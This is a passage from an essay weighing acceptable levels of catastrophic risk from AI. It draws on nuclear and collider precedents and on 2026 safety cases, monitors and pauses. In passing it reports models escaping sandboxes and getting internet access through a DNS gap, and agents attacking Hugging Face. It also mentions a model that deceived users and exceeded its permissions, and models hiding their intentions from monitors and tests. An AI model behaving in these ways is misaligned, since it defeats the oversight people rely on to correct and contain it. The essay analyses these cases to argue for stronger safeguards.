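The argument does not need that line. None of the reviewers defended running a risk of several percent, and some were uneasy about much smaller upper bounds. Dar and colleagues wanted a better bound than the one they had for heavy nuclei at the LHC, about 1 in 1,000, although the true risk might have been zero. An AI researcher who puts the risk at 10% is giving a best estimate rather than an upper bound, so the case for waiting is stronger.

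The physicists never had to decide whether to accept a large risk, because their calculations gave small ones. Nobody knows what Groves would have done if the calculations had left a 5% chance of igniting the atmosphere while Germany was still fighting. The precedents are therefore good evidence of what reassured physicists, but weaker evidence of what risks they would have refused.

### The size of the benefits

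Colliders mainly produce knowledge, whereas AI companies expect their work to cure diseases and make everyone richer. OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the gains from artificial general intelligence (AI generally smarter than humans) are so great that stopping its development forever is neither possible nor desirable.

The economist Charles Jones built a model of this trade-off in 2024, in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In a simple version, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year while it runs, and each year carries a 1% chance of extinction. People can switch it off whenever they like and keep the living standard they have reached. At the start, a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in a year. It pays to keep going until a year of life is worth

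10% ÷ 1% = 10 times a year's consumption.

That point arrives eventually, because richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption about 55-fold and carries about a 33% chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, the best choice is to run it for about four and a half years, with a 4% risk. Both risks are more than 10,000 times Compton's limit.

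The model is a serious argument against the view that only a tiny risk could ever be reasonable. It is weaker here because it treats the rate of risk as fixed, so developers can't spend a year making AI safer and collect the benefits afterwards, as the argument from precedent would require.

The cost of such a year is easy to overestimate. About 60 million people die annually. Suppose, extravagantly, that safe AI would end all death as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then cost 60 million lives, or

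60,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.75%

of everyone alive. Even then, waiting would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could easily believe that a year of safety work would achieve that.

The same person might go ahead with a risk of perhaps several percent once further work brought smaller improvements. Large benefits therefore loosen the limit for anyone who counts only people now alive. If future lives count as Kent counted them, about 10¹⁷ in all, a reduction in risk of less than one in a billion is enough to justify a year's delay.

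### A rival might build it first

According to Fortune (2026), Russell says the heads of AI companies want to slow down but cannot do so "unilaterally", because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. Dario Amodei makes a similar argument about countries. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes him calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

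Fear of a German bomb had given Compton and Oppenheimer the same reason to continue, but the project went on after Germany surrendered. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had already left, once it became clear that the Nazis were no longer pursuing a bomb. *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026) calls him the only one who did. But John Wheeler, another physicist on the project, regretted that the Allies had not built the bomb sooner. His brother had been killed in Italy in 1944.

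Whether a rival justifies the risk depends on how likely the rival is to succeed and how careless it is. Suppose a company thinks its own AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and a rival's would carry 20%. If the rival has a 40% chance of succeeding once the company stops, stopping leaves a risk of

0.4 × 20% = 8%,

which is lower than 10%. If the rival is 90% likely to succeed, stopping leaves 18%, and carrying on looks safer. But this holds only if the company's success keeps the rival from building its own system. If the rival goes ahead anyway, with the same 90% chance, the two risks combine to about 26%.

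A company that uses this argument therefore has a reason to seek an agreement, which would lower the risk from every developer. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei proposes stronger controls on exports of chips to China, partly so that American companies can be more careful. That would help only if the companies used their lead to work on safety instead of racing one another.

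### Comparing a guess with a limit

Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). A 10% estimate from an AI researcher can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). If so, calculating that 10% is 33,000 times Compton's limit gives a false impression of precision.

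The exact ratio is meaningless. But a limit on risk requires developers to show that the danger is small, and they can't show that if nobody knows how large it is. In his memoir, Compton called for a "firm and reliable conclusion" that the air would not burn. A physicist who told him that the chance was somewhere between nothing and 20%, and that this was a wild guess, would not have met that condition.

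Nor do the sceptics need to be wrong for the risk to exceed the limit. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the danger is imaginary and gives a 1% chance that the people who say 10% are right. The overall risk is

0.01 × 10% = 0.1%,

over 300 times Compton's figure. This reasoning would be unfair if the fear of AI had no more behind it than the fear of dropping a pencil. However, AI agents have already broken out of test environments, and many of the people building them describe how a more capable system could do worse.

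In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully companies train their systems, how well they can see inside them, and whether they hold a system back when something looks wrong. The atmosphere, by contrast, either could burn or could not. A limit on risk is therefore more useful for AI, because developers who can lower the risk can work until they meet the limit.

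### Correcting mistakes along the way

The 1945 test would have ignited the air almost at once or not at all. AI companies, by contrast, release one system after another, so they can find faults in a weak system and fix them before building a stronger one. OpenAI planned to do this to avoid situations in which people have only "one shot to get it right".

The approach works when a failure is visible and people survive it. By 1954 American bomb designers had nearly nine years of tests behind them, and they still misjudged how Castle Bravo's fuel would behave. They could correct the mistake because the explosion, however large, ended on its own. A capable AI system that had escaped human control might not stop. Russell compares capable AI to an aircraft that takes off with the whole world aboard, never lands, and "has to work perfectly for ever".

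OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports both sides. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company restructured its research systems to keep models off the internet. On 20 September, a model in training found a gap in the settings of DNS, the internet's address system, and got limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and built a control system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds. People noticed both failures and repaired the cause, but the first repair did not prevent the second failure.

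Correction also takes time, so developing AI in steps is safer than a single irreversible test only if people stop long enough between steps to learn something. Companies may use each new model to help build the next, so Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model can do this work. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait.

### What the physicists and the companies did first

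Before the colliders started, physicists described how a disaster would happen, made worst-case assumptions about many unknown quantities, and published their argument so that critics could challenge it. The Manhattan Project's theorists had also described a mechanism and done calculations before the Trinity test, but outsiders could not check them.

AI companies have mostly rated their systems in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "Critical" level for skill at attacking computer systems, which describes what a model can do but not how likely it is to do harm. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised to explain how it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals "to acceptable levels", without giving a number. Companies that used numbers had trouble defending them. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance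 and Safety Frameworks*, found no rigorous justification for the quantitative thresholds in Anthropic's first framework.

The nearest equivalent of the collider reports is the safety case, which engineers developed for industries where accidents can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe" to deploy in a given context. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI proposed that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear reactors would be hard, because each new level of capability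 brings new complexity.

The guidelines mainly list good practices. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should:

- check training data for tasks that reward cheating;
- track whether models recognise that they are being tested;
- attack their own sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run, to find gaps;
- keep records of what agents do in a form nobody can alter;
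- pause a run automatically when monitors detect serious misbehaviour.

These measures probably make an accident less likely, but they do not show how likely one remains. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could compare energy gained with energy lost, but OpenAI has no similar quantity to show that a model will stay under control. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use.

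Several senior managers would review each safety case, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Brookhaven's four reviewers had no veto. But the managers work for the company, and one of them may run the research department that wants the results. OpenAI's two safety committees may also review decisions, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), but one is internal and the other belongs to the board of the foundation linked to the company.

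Anthropic already gives outside evaluators access inside the company. Amodei wants Congress to require such evaluators, along with tests by government agencies or licensed third parties. Altman said OpenAI was "excited by ideas like independent auditors". According to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a joint safety standards body by early 2027. In thezvi's view, OpenAI's plan for safety cases might not be enough, but would be far ahead of current practice if fully carried out.

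The companies have been readier than the physicists to interrupt their work:

| When | Company | What it held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its next model had reached the Critical level |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | A model got past the internet restrictions |
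| September 2026 | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It deceived users more than its predecessor and exceeded its permissions |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model, for at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |

The table draws on Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), IT之家, thezvi and The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted Anthropic's delay and that the company would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

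The physicists had less reason to pause, since no experiment had gone wrong in the way they feared. The AI pauses show that a company can stop even when it has competitors. But they were mostly short, and each company decided for itself when it had done enough.

### A flaw in a safety case

In the example from Ord and colleagues, the possibility of a mistaken argument raised a reported one in a billion a thousandfold. It hardly matters to an estimate of 10%. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the reasoning behind the 10% is worthless. If catastrophe is impossible in that case, the overall risk is

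(0.9 × 10%) + (0.1 × 0%) = 9%.

If an argument puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, but has a 10% chance of being wrong, and catastrophe is certain if it is wrong, the overall risk is 19%. Doubts about the argument can make the risk negligible only if the argument is almost certainly wrong and the actual risk is almost certainly negligible.

The problem returns when a company writes a safety case to bring the 10% down. Physicists had strong reasons to think that a collider would be harmless even if a particular safety argument failed. Someone who starts at 10% has no such reassurance about AI. Take an argument with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and suppose a flaw would leave a collider with a 0.1% chance of disaster and AI with a 10% chance:

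- collider: 0.001 × 0.1% = 1 in a million;
- AI: 0.001 × 10% = 1 in 10,000.

An equally good argument leaves AI a hundred times riskier than the collider.

Several independent safeguards could do better. If an AI system could cause a catastrophe only after three of them failed, each with a 1-in-100 chance of failing, the risk would be

0.01³ × 10% = 1 in 10 million,

which is below Compton's limit. OpenAI describes its protections in this spirit, with several layers so that one failure does not lead to harm. The layers may not fail independently, however. A model that learned to hide its intentions could defeat the monitors and also pass the tests of its alignment. If such a shared weakness had a 1-in-1,000 chance of existing, the risk would be at least 1 in 10,000, or 33 times Compton's limit, however many layers the company added.

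### Proposals for a numerical limit

Russell has proposed a numerical limit. He told Whitworth that if people can accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction "has got to be" between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He presumably meant per year as well. With 8 billion people alive, that comes to 8 to 80 expected deaths a year.

His claim that AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous seems to assume a risk of about 0.1% a year. If the risk is 10% over a decade, or about 1% a year, his claim is an understatement. The table compares that 1% with his limits and with limits from nuclear power and the collider debate.

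| Limit | Per year | How many times 1% a year exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to an American reactor's core, from Engels and colleagues | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Meltdown, as Russell gives it | 1 in 10 million | 100,000 |
| Posner's break-even point for RHIC | 8 in 100 million | 125,000 |
| Extinction, Russell's looser figure | 1 in 100 million | 1 million |
| Extinction, Russell's stricter figure, and the asteroid test | 1 in a billion | 10 million |
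| Kent's limit from nuclear waste policy | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10 trillion |

Russell's starting figure, the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, is open to question. Engels and colleagues cite an American rule that the chance of damage to a reactor's core must stay below 1 in 10,000 a year, which is a thousand times looser. Applying his ratio between the meltdown and extinction limits to that rule would give an extinction limit of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year.

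His proportions are also lenient. He asks only that extinction be 10 to 100 times less likely than a meltdown. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people, extinction would kill 800,000 times as many, and a limit in proportion to deaths would be

0.0000001 ÷ 800,000 ≈ 1 in 8 trillion a year.

Comparing AI's hourly risk with the limit for aircraft is misleading because passengers spend only a few hours in the air, whereas everyone would be exposed to AI all the time. Engels and colleagues give the American limit for aircraft as one fatality per 100,000 hours. A 10% risk from AI spread over ten years is about 1 in 900,000 per hour, roughly a ninth of that limit. But someone who flew without a break for ten years at the aircraft limit would have a 58% chance of a fatal accident.

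### Showing that a system meets the limit

A developer could not show by testing that a system meets Russell's limit. To exclude a probability of 1 in 100 million with 95% confidence, it would need about

3 ÷ 0.00000001 = 300 million

trials without a failure, each of them as dangerous as real use. Nobody could run a trial in which failure meant extinction, and a model that recognised a harmless imitation might behave better in it. Argument alone would be no easier. For someone who starts at 10%, the safety case would need less than a 1-in-10-million chance of being wrong.

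In November 2026 the companies proposed limits that are not stated as probabilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for evolving limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and for developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the models, which OpenAI says has become harder as models have improved. Amodei's proposal would let the authorities block the training or use of models whose capabilities pass certain limits without matching improvements in safety.

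Capability is easier to test than the chance of extinction, but the measure OpenAI favours also has problems. It would rely partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The published values come from the company's internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. A model could also become more dangerous without predicting text any better, for instance by gaining access to more tools.

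Russell has also asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", according to NDTV. That would be more practical for smaller harms than for extinction. If a regulator required that fewer than one training run in a thousand involve a model breaking out of its sandbox, inspectors with access to the records could check within a few years whether a company had complied. They would still have to judge how far that result applied to a system capable of ending the world.
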